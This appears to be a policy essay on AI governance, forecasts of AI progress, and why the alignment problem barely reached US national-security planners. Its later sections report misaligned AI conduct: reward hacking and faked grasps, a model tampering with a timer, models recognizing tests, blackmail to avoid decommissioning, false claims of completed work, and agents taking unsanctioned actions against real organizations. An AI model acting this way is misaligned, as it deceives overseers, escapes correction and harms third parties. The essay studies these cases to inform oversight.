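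The OECD's 2019 definition of AI shows that its members had in mind a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In 2023, the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, which extended the definition to text and pictures. It also replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, since a system can learn aims in training that nobody wrote down.

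Canada and France wanted something more like the UN's climate-science panel. They launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 with 15 founding members. The United States had resisted the plan because it feared regulation, then joined, partly to counter China. The partnership's expert groups studied responsible AI, data, the future of work and commercial innovation. It avoided the subject of weapons. In 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's.

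Only the European Union wrote law. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, treated AI much as the EU treats lifts and medical devices, with rules that depend on a product's intended purpose. It had four levels:

- **Banned:** for example, government schemes that score citizens on their behaviour.
- **High-risk:** uses in areas such as hiring, schooling, credit, policing and border control, which would need risk management, good data, records and human oversight.
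- **Transparency only:** chatbots would have to tell people that they were machines, and people publishing deepfakes would have to label them.
- **Everything else:** no new duties.

The proposal excluded military AI because national security is a matter for the EU's member states. Again, the choice of forum determined what would be regulated.

This design works for a program that ranks job applicants but works badly for an LLM, which has no single intended purpose. A company that sold an LLM to sort CVs would have had to meet the high-risk rules. The laboratory that trained the model might have had no duties, even though only it could examine or change the model in depth.

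### From uses to models

EU governments, negotiating in the Council, noticed the gap before ChatGPT. Their November 2021 draft of the AI Act addressed general-purpose AI, but mainly to say that the act did not automatically apply to it. The Council reversed that position over the following year, and in June 2023 the European Parliament asked for duties on the developers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted late that year and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

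The final act keeps the four levels and adds a chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, summarize the training data and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

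$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers would cross the line at about 17 trillion fragments. GPT-3, with 175 billion and 300 billion, used about a thirtieth of the threshold.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, became a subject of diplomacy in their own right in late 2023. The G7 published a code of conduct for their developers on 30 October. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that such models could cause "catastrophic" harm. Their declaration mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and EU lawmakers put the same words into the AI Act's preamble.

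The safety emphasis faded quickly, as the names of the later summits suggest:

| Summit | Title | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on the risks of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promise to set limits on acceptable risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Declaration on inclusive AI, which the US and Britain decline to sign |
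| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits |

One result of the Bletchley summit that has survived the change of mood is an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It gives governments a common account of the evidence but imposes no obligations on them.

NSCAI complained that China had resisted a regular strategic dialogue for nearly a decade. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side may build. In November, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead.

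### What an inspector could check

Weapons treaties and agreements about AI models are both hard to verify, a problem that earlier arms control had partly solved. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, pick a missile and count its warheads. This was feasible because warheads are physical objects that take time to build and move.

Autonomy is mostly software, so an operator could set a drone to wait for approval during an inspection and change the setting afterward. An inspector could be sure what the drone can do only by reading its code, which would also reveal how to defeat the weapon. NSCAI called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It asked the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to look for ways to show that a system works as intended without giving away secrets.

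A trained model is also a file, easy to copy and hard to find. Training one leaves more evidence, because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check whether those records fit the developer's account of the run. The plan depends on knowing where the chips are, and it would show how a developer had trained a model but not whether the model is safe.

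The EU has an easier task than a treaty inspector. Companies want to sell in Europe, so the Commission can demand documents and fine those that refuse. The United States and China have no such power over each other's laboratories.

Perry World House is less pessimistic, arguing that armies adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. It adds that AI's commercial origins help, because many of the relevant standards and tests are already partly public and diplomats could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. That would make an agreement easier to write, but inspectors would still have to check whether a deployed drone runs the software that passed the test.

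## What the reports expected of the technology and of the companies building it

Hardly any diplomats asked for rules on general-purpose AI before 2023, and official forecasts had given them little reason to. Four American assessments published between 2016 and 2021 either treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, as distant or gave it little attention. The last two appeared after OpenAI published GPT-3 and the research that led to it.

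### Four official forecasts

The NSTC, the White House science council, published the first of these reports, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016. The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible policies for the next few years were nearly the same whether or not the worries were justified.

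That conclusion depends on the predicted date being right. If general AI might come in ten years, some preparations can't wait. But the NSTC sensibly guarded against being wrong by also recommending that officials track milestones in AI and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one soon.

JASON, the Pentagon's panel of scientific advisers, reported a few months later. It advised the department to keep its AGI research modest, since the area was not advancing quickly, and to put more money into AI that helps people do their jobs.

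NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The commissioners still wanted the United States to work towards it, and expected an enormous effect on the economy and security if anyone succeeded. The quoted wording is from the draft; the final report, dated March, opened the same passage by contrasting AI's "narrow and deep competencies" with what people can do.

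The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040* that spring. The report described AGI as a system that might in future match or exceed a person's capacity to understand and learn. It expected AI to bring more familiar benefits by 2040, such as better health care, safer transport and bigger harvests. It also included "runaway AI" in a short list of threats to human survival, with engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

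### The research frontier in early 2021

The draft's chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* predicted how the technology would improve. NSCAI thought the "age of deployed AI" had begun and that many of the biggest effects would come from using existing methods, some more than a decade old. It quoted one of its commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google, who had written that the question was no longer how the technology works but what it can do for you.

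They then listed what they expected researchers to work on over the next decade:

| What NSCAI expected | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems that summarize complex material and converse like people | Arrived within two years, with ChatGPT |
| Learning with fewer human labels | LLMs need no labels in their first phase of training, but they read vastly more text |
| Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic logic | Not the main route, though LLMs that write proofs for the checker Lean come close |
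| Small, efficient chips that run AI on the user's own device | Useful models run on laptops, but the strongest need data centres |
| Common-sense reasoning, helped by structured stores of knowledge | Reasoning improved greatly, mostly through more training |

The commissioners wanted machines that could converse, reason and help people solve problems that had taken years, and they got all three. They predicted the method much less well. Their source on hybrid approaches was Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of relying on deep learning alone, and their source on common sense was a knowledge base that its makers had been assembling largely by hand.

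NSCAI wrote in the draft that more general AI would require significant progress "across the research areas mentioned in this section". This claim can be tested without settling what AGI means. LLMs became far more general without much help from two of those areas, hand-built knowledge and chips in phones.

The commissioners knew about GPT-3. They cite the paper that introduced it when they describe nearly human machine-written prose as an example of progress that few people would have predicted five years earlier. In a table of current uses, they credit recent language systems with answering questions and writing computer code from a spoken or written description. But language is one of six entries in that table, alongside software that monitors cattle for signs of illness.

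In one footnote, NSCAI complains that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data and handles only narrow tasks. Two notes later, it cites the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, whose title refers to a way around both weaknesses. The commission kept both notes in its final report.

### What OpenAI had already published

GPT-3 grew out of a finding published in January 2020, fourteen months before the commission's final report. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained language models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and measured how well each predicted text that was not in its training data.

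The measure is called the loss, written *L*. It is the model's average surprise at the next word fragment, so lower is better. When a model had enough text and training, the loss depended on its size *N* in a very regular way:

$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and computing power used in training. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, mattered much less.

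For a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.30. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives about 10, so the model's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice between ten equally likely fragments. For a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion, the loss is 1.60, which is equivalent to a choice between about five. A company could therefore estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before spending the money to build it, and it needed no new idea to achieve that improvement.

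Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with GPT-3 in May 2020. They reported that the trend held, with small deviations, over a further hundredfold increase in computing power. They also ran "few-shot" tests of what the model could do, putting a task and some worked examples, usually between 10 and 100, into the text it was to continue. They did not retrain the model for these tests.

GPT-3 answered 64% of a set of trivia questions correctly when given no examples and 71% when given several. It got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about 9% of those with five digits. People judging whether short news articles were written by a person or by the largest version of GPT-3 were right about 52% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

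In the addition tests, a version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems, while the next version solved them all. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from the scaling law's formula for loss. Someone who had read both papers in 2020 could be fairly confident that bigger models would predict text better, but much less confident about which skills they would gain.

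In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that Kaplan and colleagues had put too much weight on model size and too little on the amount of training text. Laboratories then trained smaller models on more text, and later added the trial-and-error training used in today's best systems. The main idea, that developers could improve performance by using more computing power, survived these changes.

### Who was watching compute

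Some policy analysts had noticed the role of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It appeared in the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Brundage and colleagues. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint to AI alignment researchers, and credits that report and earlier papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. OpenAI's short analysis *AI and Compute*, also published in 2018, found that the amount of compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012.

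CSET brought computing power to the attention of the foreign-policy establishment. In *AI Chips* (April 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why advanced AI needs specialized chips. They calculated that a chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor offered a gain equal to 26 years of normal improvement in processors. In August, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad* told policymakers that machine-learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data, and asked them to treat computing power as a policy tool in its own right.

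Khan and Mann's work was useful, and it influenced Washington more than most of the essays on human reason or killer robots did. They didn't predict ChatGPT, but they identified what the leading systems would need most, and that was enough for making policy.

NSCAI recognized part of this. Schmidt and Work knew that the need for computing power was rising fast, but they treated this as a question of who could afford to take part. The commission's list of research frontiers omits the question of what more computing power would achieve, although the scaling laws described this.

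### What AI researchers expected

It would be unfair to blame the commissioners for missing something that nearly all experts also missed. Several surveys recorded what AI researchers thought at the time.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that, on average, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. A repeat of the survey in 2022, after AlphaZero and GPT-3 but shortly before ChatGPT, put the date only a year earlier, at 2060.

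"Decades away" was the mainstream view in January 2021, and even most people who took scaling seriously shared it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used trends in compute to forecast an even chance of AI that would transform the world by around 2050.

Experts also misjudged the near future. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems the following June. They were paid for accuracy and could read all the published work on GPT-3. The best models at the time solved about 7% of the problems, and the forecasters expected about 13%. The best score that June was 50%.

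The 2016 researchers did little better on particular skills. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but teachers began complaining about ChatGPT about three years before that. They gave AI an even chance of routinely choosing and proving theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals in about 43 years. In 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct, though Alpöge guided the approach until near the end.

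The surveys don't fully support NSCAI, however. The same researchers also put a 10% chance on machines outdoing people at every task within nine years, by 2025. That was the year by which Schmidt and Work wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready". Security planners don't normally ignore a 10% chance of something that would change the rest of their plans. The commission itself wanted defences against something that didn't yet exist, a pathogen aimed at people with certain genes.

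The surveys also showed how little anyone knew. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years, but when asked about whole occupations, they extended that to 122 years. These answers conflict, because a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job. An adviser who saw both should have concluded that researchers had no reliable date to give.

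Using only what was public in January 2021, the commission could fairly have written that most researchers expected general AI in several decades, that some thought it could come much sooner, and that language models had been improving predictably with size, so the government should watch what happened as companies built larger ones. The commission's own footnotes contained the material for the point about language models.

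In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Grace led another survey, this time of 2,778 researchers. Their even-chance date was 2047, 13 years earlier than before.

### Measuring a working day

The research group METR now offers a more concrete measure than an expert's guess. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. A model has a "time horizon" of four hours if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people four hours.

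In METR's first study, published in March 2025, GPT-3 had a time horizon of roughly ten seconds and the best model of the day about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

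METR puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

or tenfold growth. The first study had found a doubling every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. If the faster pace held until November 2027, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. That is arithmetic and not a prediction, since an exponential trend can stop at any time.

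The end points also give a slower rate than METR's, since an increase from one hour to 27 in the 20 months after March 2025 implies a doubling every 4.2 months. METR changed its tasks during that period, so the earlier and later figures aren't strictly comparable. A general or a hospital would also want a system that succeeds far more than half the time, and the horizon at high reliability is shorter.

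Whether this makes "decades away" wrong depends on how AGI is defined. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary that CNAS republished, argues that AGI has no clear definition and should not guide American policy at all. It praises the White House for leaving the term out of its July 2025 AI plan. The commentary is right about the definition. No test exists that everyone would accept as showing AGI has arrived, which makes it hard to prove either NSCAI or its critics wrong.

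But officials do not need a definition to notice a system that can do a day's skilled work. Anyone who relied on the commission's forecast would have expected AI to remain a collection of narrow tools through the 2020s, and would have been badly surprised well before the decade ended.

Another commission that answers to Congress had already abandoned the forecast by November 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the top recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. In less than four years, advice to Congress had gone from long-term study of AGI to a crash programme. Both commissions framed AI as a race, but the second made AGI the goal.

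### The resources of China

NSCAI's forecast about companies was at least as important as its forecast about the technology. In the draft's introduction, NSCAI praised the American system, in which firms compete for customers and "are not instruments of state power". But it wrote that "even large tech firms" could not be expected to match China's resources or make the big investments the United States would need to stay ahead.

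The argument runs from there to a larger role for government:

1. Leadership in AI will require very large investments.
2. China's government can direct more money at the problem than American companies can.
3. The American government must therefore join in.

The first premise was even more right than the commissioners knew, but the second already looked doubtful. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook reported spending a combined total of more than $90 billion on buildings and equipment in their 2020 financial years. Much of that went into warehouses and offices, but it shows how much the firms could raise, and three of the four had people on the commission.

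NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect capital spending of about $200 billion that year. Alphabet gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta, formerly Facebook, gave a range of $115 billion to $135 billion. At the low end, the three companies planned to spend $490 billion, about fifteen times the amount NSCAI had requested. Not all of this spending is for AI, though executives gave AI as the main reason for the increase.

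Chinese figures are smaller. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. The following month the government announced a fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan, or $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies over twenty years. These announcements understate China's resources because they leave out provincial subsidies, cheap electricity and military programmes, but the omitted support would have to be very large to close the gap.

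In defence of the draft, hardly anyone in January 2021 expected companies to spend on this scale. The spending came after ChatGPT showed that people would pay for an LLM, and a commission can't base national policy on a product that doesn't exist yet. The commissioners were also thinking about chip factories and basic research, where companies had good reasons not to invest enough at home.

The final report contains evidence for a better argument. In its chapter on strategy, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence complains that the government deploys few resources "relative to commercial investment". Federal research spending had fallen from more than 2% of national income in the 1970s to 0.7% in 2018. In their letter, Schmidt and Work worry that "only a few big companies and powerful states" will be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. If private money already exceeded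 public money by so much, companies were the most likely source of the big investments, and the question for government was how to respond.

To widen access, NSCAI proposed shared computing for researchers and, in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a National Technology Foundation that could make "big bets" and take ideas from the laboratory to the market. Private laboratories made the bet on large language models instead, and academics fell behind. According to a Stanford report cited by the Atlantic Council, university researchers with any access to AI chips typically have one to eight, while industry researchers may have thousands.

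### Companies with policies of their own

In its draft, NSCAI described the same loop of users and data that Kai-Fu Lee did, and expected it to leave a handful of companies in control of the market. The commissioners' worry was that those companies might be Chinese, and that Beijing would then use them to collect data and spread propaganda.

In this account, a company matters to national security when a state can use it. American firms are not tools of the state, so they appear as suppliers, sources of talent, or victims of theft. The commission said little about companies that are not tools of any state but still make decisions of national importance.

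There have been several such decisions since then. Anthropic investigated and shut down the Chinese hacking campaign on its own service, work that people would once have expected an intelligence agency to do. It also lost military work because of a quarrel with the Pentagon over what a private company would permit in a war.

Think tanks have since adjusted. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* starts from the observation that the private sector leads at the frontier, so commercial incentives will shape which capabilities emerge and how they spread. This is an important correction to the race framing, because a company builds what it can sell, which may be a coding assistant rather than the submarine detector a navy wants.

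The incentives may not even favour more innovation. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that the industry's preference for ever larger systems gives established technology companies a clear advantage. They control computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution, and could use that control to keep out challengers. OpenAI and Anthropic show that newcomers can still become leading developers, but both needed billions of dollars from established technology companies, which partly supports CSET's argument.

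In September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments in a White House accord with President Trump. Reuters names six that have since accepted deadlines under it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Of these, only Google had an employee on NSCAI, and Anthropic was just getting started when the commission reported. The government was asking these companies for promises, much as it does with allies, because they have something it can't easily produce itself.

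Knowledge is part of what the companies have. CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies", with the government trying to catch up. Companies had promised to share information with officials, but CNAS expected these voluntary arrangements to be insufficient as the firms had more to lose from openness. In 2016, the NSTC had similarly recommended that industry warn the government of approaching milestones, and ten years later officials still depend on the companies' willingness to tell them.

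## The alignment problem and how much of it reached policymakers

Years before officials came to depend on AI companies for warnings, safety researchers argued that a capable system may competently pursue an objective its makers did not intend. Making such a system more capable can make the outcome worse. The foreign-policy establishment's framings barely covered this danger.

### The argument about objectives

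The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and aim only to make paperclips. He added that almost any goal gives a planner reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. A competent machine could do this without malice if its goal left out something people care about.

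"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used a cleaning robot to illustrate the problem. If designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision. The paper called such failures accidents and set out five research problems. Two of these were reward hacking, in which a system earns its score in a way its designers didn't intend, and distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. Officials later took up distributional shift readily but mostly did not address reward hacking.

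In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell blamed the standard way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective. He proposed machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. An invented example shows why such a machine would let people stop it. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead without asking is worth, on average,

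$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the owner blocks the plan whenever it would do harm, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking is therefore the best choice. A machine that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by asking. Russell's scheme relies on the owner recognizing a harmful plan in time, which gets harder as the plans get more complicated.

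"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argued that training a network on the right objective may not be enough, because training selects for high scores and a network can score well while pursuing something else. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes a later example, in which researchers trained a video-game agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. Hubinger and colleagues also raised the more troubling possibility that a system which understood it was in training might behave well only until its developers released it.

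### A classifier in the snow and a robot arm

Making a system more capable fixes unreliability. Suppose an army trains an image classifier on pictures taken in summer. It labels 97% of vehicles correctly in tests, but only 55% once snow covers them. Testers can discover this by counting its mistakes on snowy pictures whose correct labels they know. Engineers then add snowy pictures to the training set, and the classifier improves.

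CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects while people watched through a camera and judged its attempts. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. To illustrate with invented figures, if the viewers approved 70% of its real attempts, because it sometimes dropped things, and 95% of its fakes, training would favour the fakes. Better motors and more practice might raise the figures to 90% and 99%, but training would still favour the fakes.

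Write *P*(*a*) for the approval that a behaviour *a* earns and *V*(*a*) for its value to the designers. Training looks for the behaviour

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(a)$$

A test that counts approvals measures the approval rate, which training has already pushed as high as it can. The robot arm would pass with 99% approval while holding nothing. To catch this, testers need to check separately whether the arm is holding anything, for example with a second camera at the side.

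ARI, a Washington group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites a newer case in which OpenAI's o3 model tampered with a timer to seem faster. An independent clock would expose that trick as easily as a second camera exposes the arm's. But a model that writes intelligence assessments may, as CNAS warns, learn to appear rigorous without being so, and nobody has a similarly simple test for rigour.

### Why TEVV finds the snow first

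The military's TEVV procedures suit the classifier well. Testers choose conditions, run the system many times and count failures. If it fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

For a system that fails 1% of the time, 300 tests give a 95% chance.

This procedure fails on the robot arm because the test has the same blind spot as the training. The coin-seeking agent is an intermediate case. A tester who thinks of moving the coin will catch its failure, just as one who thinks of snow will catch the classifier's, so unreliability and misalignment overlap. But the classifier makes scattered mistakes in the snow, while the agent runs efficiently to the wrong place. CNAS compares a logistics program that wastes some fuel with one that steadily optimizes for the wrong thing and leaves the whole supply system vulnerable.

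A system that can tell when it is being tested is the hardest to catch. Suppose it recognizes four in five of the 300 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 60 can then expose it, and the chance of catching it falls to about 45%. If it recognizes every test, the chance is zero, however many tests there are.

The assumption about four tests in five is plausible. According to CNAS, in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A model that recognizes a test does not always behave differently, so the real loss is probably smaller than calculated.

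### How the idea travelled to Washington

In a February 2019 essay for the national-security site Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe offered policymakers a simple division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure. By structure they meant how a technology changes people's incentives, for example by pressing an army to deploy a system before its rival does. Under this scheme, a system with the wrong objective counts as an accident risk, as does any other machine that behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

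In 2021, CSET's *AI Accidents* sorted accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. The classifier in the snow is a robustness failure. The robot arm is a specification failure, in which a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers intended. In an assurance failure, operators cannot properly monitor or control a system. A think tank that officials read had put part of the alignment problem into plain words, but its brief came out some months after NSCAI had reported.

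NSCAI covered trustworthy AI in the seventh chapter of its report. The commission's summary, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, describes failure in terms of false positives, false negatives, brittleness at the edges of a system's competence, bias and deliberate attack, but does not list a wrong objective.

The commission proposed remedies that matched its diagnosis: aggressive stress testing, components that check their own inputs and outputs, and designs that limit the damage when one part fails. In a footnote, it suggested labeling systems with the narrow task engineers had designed and tested them for, which makes sense for a classifier but not for an LLM.

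Some of the remedies would help with misalignment anyway. NSCAI asked for research on interpretability, so that users could understand whether a system was operating as intended, and for ways to monitor systems in use. Engineers need both interpretability and monitoring to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. The commission also admitted that there was "less science" about why, when and how AI fails than about other systems, which was a good reason to consider faults it had not listed.

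### One clause in fifteen pages

Safety researchers could put the argument to the commission directly when NSCAI invited public comments in May 2020. On 30 September, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI sent a joint 15-page reply, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, is Russell's group at Berkeley, which aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

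The joint comment raises the alignment problem in a single clause, while it gives climate change and infectious disease a long paragraph each. Under the heading "Complex systems failures", the three groups say that AI in power grids or nuclear command systems may fail because of internal malfunctions, unexpected interactions with its surroundings, or "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals". They do not explain the term or give an example. They advise taking extreme care and using AI in such systems at first for jobs like spotting anomalies and alerting staff.

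The groups gave AGI one sentence, which said it might arrive "in coming years or decades" and deserved attention for its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". Their footnote refers the commissioners to Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay, which mentions unintended results, but doesn't cite Bostrom or Russell.

Other parts of the comment come closer to the alignment problem without naming it. The three groups wanted TEVV to cover tail risks (unlikely failures with catastrophic results) and an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office, to review the process. They asked the federal government to fund safety research and hold talks with rivals about AI safety. They also warned that new methods could remove the need for labelled data, four months after the GPT-3 paper showed how much a model could learn without it.

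### Why it stayed so small

The most obvious explanation for the comment is that the groups chose their language tactically. They used the commission's vocabulary throughout, quoted Richard Danzig on accidents and cited a RAND war game on escalation. They said they had written together partly to highlight a consensus, and three organizations with different interests will tend to agree on what is least controversial. But the groups didn't explain their choices, so this is an inference from the text. They may just have thought that pandemics and arms races were more urgent in the autumn of 2020.

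Tactics cannot explain the commission's own silence, and neither can ignorance. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

The commissioners, like most researchers, thought general AI was decades away, and that explains more. A reader who associated alignment with superintelligent machines could conclude that the subject could wait. But reward hacking doesn't require general AI. The robot arm example dates from 2017, and a procurement officer could have met the same fault in a much simpler product.

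In 2020 the evidence for misalignment was thin, mostly theory and small demonstrations with games and robots, and a commission that asks Congress for billions of dollars needs stronger support than that. Yet the same commissioners warned of gene-targeted pathogens that nobody had built. They seem to have accepted speculation more easily when the danger came from a hostile government. Misalignment involves no such enemy, since the systems' makers are usually well-meaning American engineers, whom the race framing counted as an asset.

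The commission's mandate is the weakest of the four explanations. Congress told NSCAI to address the country's security needs "comprehensively". In Section 1051, it also told the commission to consider the evolution of AI and "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI reminded the commissioners of this second instruction in a footnote. Alignment fits within those words. The mandate rested on the assumption that the country needed more AI, but members could still ask whether the systems would do what people wanted.

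Timing probably mattered too. In July 2020, NSCAI released an early version of *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, whose concepts shaped chapter 7. The joint comment arrived two months later.

### What models did in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer have to rely on toy examples. In June 2025, according to CNAS, Anthropic placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, models facing decommissioning discovered that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly tried blackmail. Critics found the scenario unrealistic, and the researchers admitted that real deployments would rarely combine so many pressures to misbehave.

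OpenAI found milder faults in conversations representative of ordinary use. Its GPT-5 model sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its written reasoning showed the claims were false. CNAS notes that misbehaviour outside the laboratory had so far been less severe than in experiments.

Some of this comes from how companies now train models. Since late 2024, they have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as passing a set of software checks. A trick that passes the checks earns the same reward as a real solution. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat this way also became more inclined to deceive and sabotage in unrelated settings. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect, apparently because they no longer learned to treat cheating as breaking the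 rules.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which the model's actions affected people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet available, and the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This fault resembles the robot arm's, but Mythos 5 can do far more damage.

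Four earlier incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and Claude broke into real organizations' systems. A person who believed the evaluators might have done the same, so these incidents are weaker evidence of a wrong objective than the British test.

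Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests such incidents are rare. But an earlier, quicker search had missed one of the four, and the larger one used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. CNAS cautions that checking one model with another works only if the two are sufficiently independent.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

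### What developers say about the risk

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was reporting the danger from misalignment as "low", a higher rating, though the two reports don't cover exactly the same thing.

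Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the newer judgment by arguing that the company's models probably cannot do much in secret, that a severe fault running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower faults. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which bears directly on the second claim.

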